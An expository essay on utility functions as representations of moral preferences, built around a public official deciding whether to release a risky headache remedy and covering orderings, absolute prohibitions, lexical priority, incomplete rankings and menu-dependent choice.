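# Utility functions over actions as a representation of moral preferences

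## What does it mean to give a moral choice a number?

A utility function over actions assigns a number to each thing a person could do in some situation, with higher numbers for actions the person ranks higher. Economists mostly use such functions for consumers choosing between goods, but they can also represent the preferences of someone who, on moral grounds, ranks keeping a promise above breaking it. This applies the tools of decision theory, the study of how a person's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together, to rankings from moral philosophy. Some of these rankings are awkward to put into numbers, especially those that include something a person must never do.

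### The remedy case

Suppose a public official controls the only stock of a new headache remedy. Releasing it would bring a total benefit b, which grows with the number of headaches it cures, but would also kill one innocent person with probability p. The official can only release the remedy or withhold it. This is a binary action, which means a choice with two options.

In the simplest version chance plays no part. Either the remedy certainly kills someone (p = 1) or it certainly kills nobody (p = 0), and the official knows which. If it is harmless there is little to discuss. If it kills, an official who thinks that curing headaches cannot justify a killing will withhold it, and in numbers that ranking is

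u(withhold) > u(release).

Any two numbers in the right order will do: 1 and 0, or 7 and −40.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith starts from a similar case, a choice between taking an innocent person's life and giving each of a number of other people a mild, short headache. Some people hold that the headaches are always the right choice, however many people get one. Smith calls this principle "lives over headaches", and notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obviously true while Alastair Norcross argued against it. In Smith's case, the person who refuses to kill has to cause the headaches, whereas the official who withholds the remedy only leaves them uncured. Withholding is therefore, if anything, easier to defend.

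### Preferences and orderings

The inequality is shorthand for a preference, a word with a narrower meaning here than in ordinary talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more choice-worthy. The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as choice-worthy as". Strict preference is weak preference in one direction only, and indifference is weak preference in both. So the official strictly prefers withholding if withholding seems to her at least as choice-worthy as releasing, but not the reverse.

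Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. A moral preference has to be such a judgement, ranking one action above another on moral grounds, whatever the person would enjoy. Many economists instead define a preference as a pattern of choice, but this definition fits moral cases badly. Suppose an official withholds a remedy because she thinks that is morally better. If she withheld it only because her superior had threatened to sack her, she would behave the same way without ranking the actions morally.

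A set of pairwise preferences forms an ordering if it meets two conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person ranks at least one of them as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. With only two options there is no room for a cycle, so give the official a third: a weaker remedy that cures fewer headaches and leaves one person deaf instead of dead. Suppose she ranks withholding above the weak remedy, the weak remedy above the full one, and the full one above withholding. No numbers can match this. They would have to satisfy

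u(withhold) > u(weak) > u(full) > u(withhold),

and then u(withhold) would be larger than itself.

Philosophers have disputed both conditions. If preference is just choice, completeness is guaranteed, because the official has to do something. But if preference is judgement, she may have no view on how one person's deafness compares with ten million headaches, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking any condition that rationality does impose.

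Larry Temkin doubts that "better than" is transitive because different features may matter in different comparisons, such as the severity of the harm in one pair and the number of people helped in another. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so anyone who judges betterness is already committed to it. The more famous defence of transitivity is the money pump. A person with a cyclic ranking will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her where she started with less money. This is a good reason to avoid cycles, but it is a financial one, and an official with a cyclic moral ranking could reasonably object that her finances are irrelevant to what is morally better. Broome's argument, if it works, answers that objection.

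With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are all that a numerical representation needs; larger sets can need more.

### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

The pairs (1, 0) and (7, −40) represent the same official's preference, because both give the first action the higher number. The numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so the size of the gap (1 in the first pair, 47 in the second) has no meaning. Any change that keeps the order gives an equally good utility function.

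Ordinal numbers stop being useful once outcomes depend on chance. For example, a headache remedy might have an even chance of killing one person. The best outcome is that headaches are cured and nobody dies, the next best is that nothing happens, and the worst is that headaches are cured but one person dies. If we number these outcomes 2, 1 and 0, releasing the remedy averages 1, the same as withholding it. If we change the 2 to 10, releasing averages 5 and looks far better. If we instead change the 1 to 1.9, withholding looks better. The order of the outcomes is the same in all three cases, so the verdict depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

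Cardinal numbers represent the relative sizes of the differences between options as well as their order, so assigning them requires more information about the person's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to get it. For example, an official could be offered remedies with various chances of killing, to find the chance at which she is indifferent between releasing the remedy and withholding it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, and the death is assigned 0 and the harmless cure 1, then withholding must be assigned 0.999, the probability-weighted average of the gamble's outcomes.

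The zero and the unit are still a matter of taste, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiply everything by 1,000 and subtract 999, and the harmless cure gets 1, withholding gets 0 and the death gets −999. What survives every such rescaling is the ratio of the gaps: for this official, the drop from doing nothing to a death is 999 times the step up from doing nothing to a harmless cure. (An official who would refuse at every chance above zero, however small, gives the method nothing to measure.)

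### Whose numbers they are

These numbers are subjective, in the sense that they record the agent's own ranking. It is easy to read more into them.

The numbers in a utility function over actions do not measure how well the agent fares. Economists once used "utility" to mean something like pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences traces the break with that usage to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons. The word stayed in use for numbers that represent preferences. So u(withhold) can be higher than u(release) even if an official expects a promotion and a grateful public from releasing a remedy, and sleepless nights from withholding it.

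A utility function that represents someone's preferences does not measure how good the actions really are. An official who thinks that enough cured headaches outweigh a life also has a utility function, with u(release) highest, and nothing in the mathematics shows that she is wrong. Smith deliberately interprets the numbers as objective values instead, so that the highest-scoring actions are the morally permitted ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a broader interpretation, on which utility has to represent something like the strength of the reasons for choosing an outcome, and those reasons need not depend only on how good the outcome is. The formulas are the same on all these interpretations, but they support different conclusions, since showing that the official's ranking is coherent does not show that it is right.

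These numbers also can't be compared between people. If two officials both put withholding at 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, that doesn't mean a death matters equally to both. Each scale runs from that official's worst outcome to her best, and nothing establishes how to convert one scale to the other.

### Actions, outcomes and lotteries

So far the numbers have applied sometimes to actions and sometimes to outcomes. This causes few problems under certainty, because each action leads to exactly one outcome, and Smith's formal model equates the two in that case.

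The description of an outcome matters. If the outcome of releasing the remedy is only "headaches cured, one person dead", the same description fits a world in which the remedy was safe and the same person died in a fall. Many moral views depend on the difference between these two cases. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel writes that utilitarianism gives priority to what will happen, while absolutism gives priority to what one is doing. Someone who wants to assign numbers to outcomes and keep this difference can include the act in the outcome, as in "the official killed someone by releasing the remedy". Assigning numbers to the actions themselves also keeps the difference, without having to redescribe the outcome.

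Once p lies strictly between 0 and 1, releasing the remedy is a lottery, an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(release) = p × u(death) + (1 − p) × u(harmless cure).

With the official's earlier numbers (−999 for the death, 1 for the harmless cure, 0 for withholding), releasing the cure scores 1 − 1,000p, where p is the chance that it kills. Releasing scores 0.9 if that chance is 1 in 10,000, which is better than withholding, but −9 if it is 1 in 100, which is worse.

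Why rank lotteries by this sum and not some other way? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer, in 1944, was to derive it from four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
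- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign each outcome a real number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The argument derives the numbers from the preferences, so the official need never have calculated an expected utility.

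### Absolute prohibitions and thresholds

An absolute prohibition is a moral rule that no amount of benefit can justify breaking. PhilPapers' *Moral Absolutes* distinguishes this from a rarer use of "absolute", for rules that bind every person in every society. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives the example that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. For the official deciding whether to release a remedy that is certain to kill, an absolute prohibition on killing means that u(withhold) > u(release) for every value of the benefit b.

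Many people who believe in moral constraints do not treat them as absolute. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts the traditional Roman Catholic position, that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with the position that a constraint always counts for something but may give way, especially to avoid a catastrophe. In *Deontology*, Rawling calls a prohibition that holds only up to a certain point a "threshold constraint". An official with a threshold T could have u(withhold) = 0 and u(release) = b − T. She withholds the remedy when b is below T, but when b is above T she releases it and someone dies.

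Now look at one choice on its own. The remedy cures ten thousand headaches and kills one person, and both the absolutist and an official with a high threshold withhold it. Both get the numbers 1 and 0. Nothing in that pair of numbers shows which official is which, and no cleverer pair would help. The difference appears only across a series of choices in which b keeps growing: u(release) eventually overtakes u(withhold) for one official and never does for the other. (Whether "never" takes an infinite number is a separate question.)

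The definition needs one more restriction. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that a classical utilitarian also has an absolute prohibition, on failing to maximise utility. To keep the term from covering almost every moral theory, they require that the forbidden kind of action be independent of the alternatives. This excludes "doing less good than one could have done" but still allows a prohibition on killing an innocent person. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers this requirement not quite right. On his account, a privileged set of considerations, such as respect for the person who would die, must settle whether the act is forbidden, whatever the other reasons in its favour, and those considerations may include a comparison with the other options. He also points out that an absolutist verdict about acts that are certain to kill implies nothing about acts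 that only risk killing. An official who would never release a remedy that is sure to kill could consistently either release or withhold one that kills with a probability of one in a million.

### Arithmetic with infinity

The most common way to model an absolute prohibition is to give the forbidden outcome a utility of minus infinity. Ordinary real numbers do not include such a thing, so the model uses the extended reals: the real numbers together with two extra elements, +∞ and −∞. Every real number lies above −∞ and below +∞. The rules that matter here are short:

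- x + (−∞) = −∞ for every real number x.
- c × (−∞) = −∞ for every positive real number c.
- (+∞) + (−∞) is undefined.

Under certainty, the addition rule gives the absolutist what she wanted. However large the benefit b is, b + (−∞) is still −∞, which is lower than the real number assigned to withholding.

Multiplying −∞ by any positive probability, however small, gives −∞. In a military example from *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), a commander can test a missile. The test succeeds with probability 0.996, an outcome worth 10. With probability 0.004, the missile hits a building and kills the civilians inside, an outcome worth −∞. The expected utility of firing is 9.96 + (−∞), which is −∞, against 0 for holding fire. Likewise, in the official's case, EU(release) is −∞ for every p above zero. At p = 0, 0 × (−∞) equals 0 by the usual convention in probability theory, so a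 death that cannot happen adds nothing to the sum.

Mathematicians leave ∞ − ∞ undefined because any value would contradict the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If it equaled a real number c, then c + 1 would have to equal c, because adding 1 to +∞ leaves +∞ unchanged. It can't equal +∞ or −∞ either, because reversing the signs gives −∞ + ∞, which is the same sum in another order, so the value would have to equal its own negative.

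Cardinal utility is supposed to make differences in utility meaningful, but the difference between two actions valued at −∞ is undefined rather than zero. This also causes a practical problem. If the official values saving a life at +∞ and taking a life at −∞, a remedy that might do either has no defined expected utility, so she can't compare giving it with withholding it.

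## When can a ranking of actions be turned into real numbers?

For a short list of actions, counting is enough. Each action gets the number of actions on the list that the official ranks no higher than it, itself included:

u(a) = the number of actions ranked no higher than a.

Suppose the official has four options. She can withhold the remedy, release the weak version, release the full version as tablets, or release the full version as a syrup. The weak version leaves one person deaf, and the full version kills one person in either form. She ranks withholding first and the weak version second, with the tablets and the syrup tied at the bottom. If each option's number is how many options rank no higher than it, including itself, the tablets and the syrup each get 2, the weak version gets 3, and withholding gets 4.

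This works for any finite list. If she ranks a above b, then by transitivity every action ranked no higher than b is also ranked no higher than a, so a's count includes all of b's. It also includes a itself, which b's count does not, so u(a) > u(b). Tied actions have the same actions at or below them, so they get the same number. The ranking must also be complete, because the numbers would rank even a pair she had no view on.

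### Infinite lists

Counting can break down when the list is infinite. Suppose the official may release any number of batches of the full remedy, and each batch kills one person. She ranks withholding first, then one batch, then two, and so on. Every action has infinitely many others below it, so every count is infinite.

The way round this is to let actions further down the list count for less. Write the actions as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, in any order (a set whose members fit on such a list is countable). The nth action gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and each action's utility is the total weight of everything ranked below it:

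u(a) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which aₙ ranks below a.

The weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so no total is infinite. If a ranks above b, a's total includes everything in b's total plus the weight of b.

If the list order is withholding, one batch, two batches, these get ½, ¼ and ⅛ respectively. The first drop is larger than the second only because of the order of the list, not because the first death is judged worse than the second. Swapping the first two entries raises withholding to ¾ and leaves the other numbers the same.

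In his standard textbook *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) proves the same result by going down the list and giving each new action a number above, below or between the numbers already in use. There is always room, because a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers) lies between any two different numbers. He also points out that the converse holds for sets of any size. If the numbers match the ranking in both directions, the ranking must be complete and transitive.

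### What "twice as wrong" would need

Because the numbers are ordinal, 16, 9, 4 and 4 represent the official's ranking of her four options as well as 4, 3, 2 and 2 did. A function represents her ranking exactly when it is a strictly increasing transformation of the original, and no such function measures how strongly she feels, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*.

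Suppose someone assigns 0 to withholding, −10 to deafening a person and −20 to killing one, and concludes that killing is twice as wrong as deafening. Cubing the numbers gives 0, −1,000 and −8,000, which would make killing eight times as wrong. Adding 5 to the original numbers gives 5, −5 and −15, which would make it three times as wrong. All three sets of numbers give the same ranking, so their ratios don't measure how much more wrong killing is than deafening.

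The official could use gambles to determine the ratios of the gaps between actions, and then say that killing is twice as far below withholding as deafening is. This is probably what most people mean by "twice as wrong".

### Debreu's theorem

Benefits and probabilities can vary continuously, in which case no list can contain all the actions, because the real numbers are uncountable. A utility function may still exist. For example, if harmless remedies differ only in their benefit b, and the official prefers more benefit to less, then u = b represents her ranking.

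What matters is whether a countable set of actions can serve as markers along the ranking, like the marks on a ruler. The general result is known as Debreu's theorem, after the economist Gerard Debreu, whose work on it dates from 1954:

A complete and transitive ranking of actions has a real-valued utility function if and only if there is a countable set of actions such that, whenever a ranks above b, some action in the set ranks between them or ties with one of them.

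This property is order-separability. The harmless remedies have it, because the remedies with rational benefits can be the markers.

Given the markers, the utility function comes from the same weighting method, with the nth marker getting the weight 2⁻ⁿ. An action's utility is the sum of the weights of the markers below it, counted twice, and of the markers tied with it, counted once. If a ranks above b, the marker between them adds more to a's total than to b's, and no other marker adds less, so a has the higher utility.

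The converse, that a ranking with a utility function must have markers, is harder to prove. Part of the proof concerns jumps, the term Giarlotta (2004) uses in *Representable Lexicographic Products* for pairs of actions with one ranked above the other and nothing ranked in between. A ranking with a utility function can have only countably many jumps, because each jump leaves a gap between two utilities, each gap contains a rational number that no other gap contains, and there are only countably many rational numbers.

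Fishburn admits that order-separability has no simple, intuitive interpretation. It is easier to understand by looking at a ranking that lacks it, and there is a good example in moral philosophy.

### Why lexical priority can fail

Suppose the official chooses between remedies that differ in the probability p of killing someone and in the benefit b. She gives p lexical priority, which means she always chooses the remedy with the lower p and considers b only when the probabilities are exactly equal. People also use such rules in everyday choices. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) cites a 2007 study by Yee and colleagues in which about two thirds of the subjects used them to evaluate smartphones.

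The obvious candidate for a utility function, u = b − Mp with M enormous, does not represent the official's ranking. Let b be the number of headaches cured, p the risk, and M a trillion. Suppose one remedy is riskier than another by one in a million but cures ten million more headaches. It loses a million points for the added risk and gains ten million for the headaches, so it gets the higher utility, even though the official ranks it lower. With a larger M, the same thing happens at smaller differences in risk.

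No other formula works either. Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, contain a short proof of this kind, which applies to the official as follows.

1. Suppose a utility function u does exist. For every probability p, consider two remedies that both kill with probability p, one with benefit 1 and the other with benefit 2. The official prefers the second, so u(p, 2) > u(p, 1). Between these two numbers lies an interval on the number line that belongs to p.
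2. Take any higher probability q. Even the worse remedy at p beats the better remedy at q, so u(p, 1) > u(q, 2). The whole interval for p therefore lies above the whole interval for q, and the two do not overlap.
3. Each interval contains a rational number. Because the intervals do not overlap, different probabilities get different rational numbers.
4. There are uncountably many probabilities between 0 and 1 and only countably many rational numbers, so this is impossible. No such function exists.

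Shi and colleagues explain intuitively that if one consideration dominates another, each level of the dominant consideration must leave space on the number line for the lesser one, but a continuous quantity leaves no space between its levels.

The problem lies in the real numbers, which do not have enough room for a ranking like the official's, and not in the ranking itself. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and she can apply it in seconds by comparing two probabilities and, if they match, two benefits. In *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, Mandler (2020) argues that whether a preference has a utility function is a fairly blunt test of its simplicity, and proposes looking at how concisely a sequence of yes-or-no criteria can express it.

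### Yes-or-no prohibitions

Now suppose the official knows for certain what each remedy will do. The consideration that comes first is whether it kills anyone, which is a yes-or-no matter, and b again breaks ties. This ranking does have a utility function:

u = b/(1 + b) if the action kills someone,
u = 1 + b/(1 + b) if it does not.

The fraction b/(1 + b) grows with b but never reaches 1, so every action that kills scores below 1, however many headaches it cures. Withholding kills nobody and has no benefit, so it scores exactly 1. A harmless remedy with benefit 1 scores 1.5, while a killing with a benefit of ten million scores about 0.9999999.

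The dominant consideration can have more than two levels. If n is the number of people killed, −n + b/(1 + b) always ranks an action with fewer deaths higher. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that a lexical ranking has a utility function if and only if at most one of its considerations takes uncountably many values and any such consideration comes last.

Whether a utility function exists therefore depends on the order of priority, which has little to do with how strict the morality is. An official who looks first at the benefit and uses killing only to break ties has no utility function, although few people would call her an absolutist about killing. The earlier interval proof also applies to her, since it needed only two levels of the lower-priority consideration.

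In practice, this shouldn't much worry someone who cares first about the probability of killing. If her estimates always come to six decimal places, then −1,000,000p + b/(1 + b) represents her ranking, because the smallest possible difference in p is worth 1 point and any benefit is worth less than that. Shi and colleagues' theorem even covers the case in which p can be any rational number. In that case, each probability gets its own small gap on the number line, with a width that depends on the probability's place in an arbitrary list. The impossibility applies to her principle, which covers every possible probability, and it never arises for a finite set of estimates.

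### Near-ties and cycles

An official might think it silly to reject a far better remedy over a one-in-a-billion difference in risk. She could sort the probabilities into bands, say by rounding them to the nearest thousandth, and treat those in the same band as tied. That gives her countably many levels and hence a utility function. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary. For example, 0.00149 falls in the same band as 0.00051 but not in the same band as 0.00151, which is much closer to it.

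It seems more sensible to ignore any difference in p smaller than 0.001 and go by the benefit instead. Consider three options:

| Option | Probability of killing | Benefit (millions of headaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Mild remedy | 0.0006 | 2 |
| Strong remedy | 0.0012 | 3 |

She ranks the mild remedy above withholding, because the difference in risk is too small to count and the benefit is larger. For the same reason, she ranks the strong remedy above the mild one. But the strong remedy is 0.0012 riskier than withholding. That difference does count, so she ranks withholding above the strong remedy, and her reasonable-looking rule produces a cycle.

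Counting gives all three options the number 2 here, because each has exactly two options ranked no higher than it, itself and the one it beats. These numbers are wrong because they represent the official as indifferent between all three, when the official has a strict preference in every pair.

Requiring less of the numbers doesn't help her. A one-way function gives a higher number to a than to b whenever she ranks a above b, but it may also give different numbers to actions she has not ranked. According to Fishburn's later survey *Ordinal measurement*, a ranking of countably many options has such a function if and only if it contains no cycles.

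Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) describes moral views that are hard to represent even as a ranking, because whether an action is permissible depends on which other options are available, or because none of the available options is permissible.

### Missing comparisons

Incompleteness is a less serious problem than a cycle. In Fishburn's funding example, someone thinks that $1,000 is about the right allocation and prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. If we treat "no sure preference" as a tie, $1,080 must have the same number as both $955 and $950, but $955 must have a higher number than $950.

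The official has the same problem if she cannot say whether curing ten million headaches is worth making one person deaf. Suppose an improved remedy cures a thousand more headaches and still leaves one person deaf. If the original remedy were exactly as good as withholding it, the improved one would have to be better than withholding. She may well have no view about that comparison either.

A one-way function exists for her, at least when the options are countable, but it will assign a number to both the remedy and withholding. Anyone reading those numbers would infer that she prefers one option or ranks them equally, when she does neither.

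Using a set of several functions avoids this. Action a ranks at least as high as action b if and only if every function u in the set has u(a) ≥ u(b). McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) call such a set a multi-representation in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

For example, let H be the number of headaches cured, in millions, and D the number of people left deaf. The official is sure that one person's deafness matters at least as much as 5 million headaches and no more than 20 million, and has no view within that range. Two functions are enough:

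u₁ = H − 5D and u₂ = H − 20D.

Both functions give withholding the remedy a score of 0. A remedy that leaves one person deaf and cures 30 million headaches scores 25 and 10, so it ranks above withholding. With 2 million cures, it scores −3 and −18 and ranks below. With 10 million, it scores 5 and −10. Because one score is positive and the other negative, she has no ranking between this remedy and withholding. A thousand extra cures raise both scores by 0.001, so the improved remedy ranks above the original, but she still has no ranking between it and withholding.

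*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) treats such a ranking as the comparisons on which several complete rankings all agree. Each utility function can be thought of as one way of filling the gaps in the official's ranking. She still has to act when the functions disagree, and the set provides no way to choose among them.

Completeness has been doubted since the modern theory began. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, found the assumption hard to accept even as a norm for rational people.

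Any ranking that is transitive and ranks each action at least as high as itself has a multi-representation, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. One such representation has a function for each action c that gives 1 to every action ranked at least as high as c and 0 to all the others.

- If a ranks at least as high as b, then a also ranks at least as high as everything b does, so no function gives b a higher number than a.
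- If every function gives a at least as high a number as b, look at the function for b itself. It gives b the number 1, so it must give a the number 1 too, which means that a ranks at least as high as b.

A set of functions, like a single function, can represent only a transitive ranking, which rules out cycles. If every function in the set assigns a at least as high a value as b, and b at least as high a value as c, then every function also assigns a at least as high a value as c.

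The construction covers the official who gives the probability of killing strict priority over benefit, but representing her ranking takes uncountably many functions. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) shows that whenever a countable set of functions represents a ranking, there is another countable set in which every function also preserves each strict preference and gives equal numbers only to ties. Because her ranking is complete, any one of those functions would be an ordinary utility function for it, and the non-overlapping intervals show that it has none.

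## Can any conduct at all be described as maximising a utility function?

The official who puts the probability of killing strictly first has no utility function for her principle as a whole. What she does on a particular day is much easier to fit. Give 1 to the action she takes and 0 to everything else she could have done:

u(a) = 1 if she does a, and u(a) = 0 if she does not.

If an official withholds a remedy, we can assign 1 to withholding it and 0 to releasing it, so she has maximised utility. If she releases it and someone dies, we can swap the numbers, and she has still maximised utility. We can do the same for an official who decides by tossing a coin. A utility function built this way is a trivial fit, because we could build one after the fact for any conduct, and so it doesn't rule any conduct out.

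The constant function, which gives every action the same number, also rules nothing out, because whatever she does ties for the top score. An observer can exclude this function by insisting that she strictly prefers what she chooses. But that requirement doesn't exclude the function that gives 1 to her choice and 0 to every other action, since it already ranks her choice strictly highest.

### Dewey's proof

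Perhaps this works only because the example contains a single act. An agent that acts many times, and reacts to what it observes, looks harder to fit. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, a paper on what artificial agents should maximise, shows that it is no harder. He considers agents that assign utility to their whole history of actions and observations and act so as to maximise its expected value. Every agent has an equivalent of this kind:

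1. Let A be the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives its next action for every possible history so far.
2. Give a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one that A gives at that point, and 0 if even one is not.
3. Following A throughout guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, and any departure from A brings 0. A maximiser with this utility function therefore behaves exactly as the original agent does.

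An official who follows a very odd rule still counts as a maximiser. For example, she might release the remedy on odd-numbered days, unless the last batch killed someone, in which case she releases two batches. Dewey had found a characteristic pattern of behaviour in agents that maximise a reward signal, and he would have liked a similar result for agents that maximise a utility function. He points out that there can't be one, because every agent is a maximiser in this sense.

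But writing down this utility function requires the complete rule A, and anyone who has A already knows what the official will do, so describing the official as maximising utility adds nothing. By contrast, the official with a threshold T assigns b − T to releasing and 0 to withholding, and an observer could estimate T from twenty of her decisions and use it to predict the twenty-first. Dewey's proof gives no reason to think that every agent has a utility function this short.

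### What recurring actions rule out

The claim that someone maximises a utility function rules out some patterns of choice only when the same actions appear in more than one choice. Suppose the official faces withholding, the weak remedy (which deafens one person) and the full remedy (which kills one) two at a time. There are three pairs and she can choose either action in each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Three actions have only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings, and each ordering produces a different pattern. The other two patterns are cycles, one in each direction, and no utility function fits them.

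With n actions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 patterns of strict choice, of which n! come from an ordering:

| Actions | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Orderings | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

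So a single binary action excludes nothing at all, while ten actions compared in every pair exclude nearly everything.

Adding larger menus rules out a larger share of the possible patterns. If the official also has to pick one action from all three, there are 24 patterns, and still only 6 fit, because her ordering already determines what she picks from the full menu. If there are four actions and she chooses from every menu of two or more, 24 of the 20,736 patterns fit.

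These counts depend on three assumptions. First, the observer sees pairs that close a loop. If he sees only the choice between withholding and the weak remedy and the choice between the weak remedy and the full one, all four patterns fit some ordering. Second, the choices reflect strict preferences. Otherwise a constant function, which represents the official as indifferent throughout, fits a cycle. Third, her preferences stay the same while he watches, since a cycle that takes three years may only mean that she changed her mind.

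### Labelling each action by its alternative

All this content disappears if the observer describes each action together with the alternative available to her. The weak remedy becomes two options, "releasing the weak remedy when the alternative is withholding" and "releasing the weak remedy when the alternative is the full one". Describing the other actions in the same way gives six options in total, each of which occurs in exactly one pair. All 8 patterns then fit, because a cycle needs options that occur in more than one pair. The observer can give 1 to the option she takes in each pair and 0 to the other, which is the trivial fit again. The same method works for any number of actions. Adding dates instead of alternatives has the same effect, because "releasing the remedy on 3 March 2020" happens only once.

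Splitting one option into two is enough to break a cycle of three preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. He picks Fiat over Renault and Renault over Volkswagen, but Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" goes at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom, the ranking is transitive. The method doesn't depend on the details of the example, so it would work for anybody with cyclic preferences.

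### Choices that depend on the menu

Sensible people need such labels too, not only people like Herb, so the observer can't ban them. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If it holds two, she takes one. She is only being polite, but adding the second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the usual conditions for consistent choice.

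Politeness can also make choices between pairs cyclic. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version in which a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what the chooser believes. Someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain how an ordinary ranking can produce this. The guest ranks tea in a house presumably free of cocaine first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and cocaine itself last. An invitation to tea alone could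 come from either kind of house, but once the acquaintance offers cocaine, the guest knows it is the kind he ranks below staying at home.

The same thing could happen to the official. She is about to release a remedy when the manufacturer proposes a further option, releasing it with a compensation fund for bereaved families. She learns from this that the manufacturer expects deaths, so she withholds the remedy, even though her ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

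Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

Bossert and Suzumura accept that the observer needs outside information, and ask what he can test once he has it. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one must not take from it. The apple norm forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. A guest who takes nothing therefore reveals no preference for nothing over an apple, since the norm ruled out the apple. Her choices are evidence only about permitted options. If they have shown a permitted option to be at least as good as every permitted option on some menu, that option must be among those she chooses from the menu. Bossert and Suzumura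 prove that a ranking fits her choices under the norm exactly when this condition holds, though the ranking need not be transitive.

So the polite guest can still choose inconsistently. Suppose she takes an apple from a basket of two apples, but takes nothing when the basket also holds an orange. The norm against taking the last apple does not explain the difference, because both baskets hold two apples.

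Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on which pairs a norm may forbid, and they do not claim that every norm is a good one. An observer who writes the norm after seeing the choices can forbid everything on each menu except what the guest took. Any conduct then passes the test, so the test is informative only if the observer knows the norm beforehand.

### Which differences make two options distinct?

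John Broome asked the general question behind these cases, which is when two options count as different. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward" are different options. But if any difference at all can separate two options, nobody has cyclic preferences.

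An official could have moral preferences of the same shape:

- She ranks the full remedy above withholding, because she thinks it cures enough headaches to justify a death.
- She ranks withholding above the weak remedy, because the weak one cures too few to justify deafening anybody.
- She ranks the weak remedy above the full one, because she will not kill when something less harmful is available.

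That is a cycle, and her reasons for it are at least as good as Maurice's. The cycle disappears if killing someone when a milder remedy was available counts as a different option from killing someone when none was available.

Filipović reports that Broome counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The official's outcomes are distinct by this test if having a milder option affects whether a killing is justified. Herb's presumably are not, because he cares only about returns and so has no reason to value the same shares differently depending on what else is for sale.

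Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations are. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues that this position is unstable. Transitivity doesn't constrain people's actual choices unless there is some restriction on how they may describe their options. But such a restriction means that rationality sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between two particular things, which is the kind of requirement Humeans reject.

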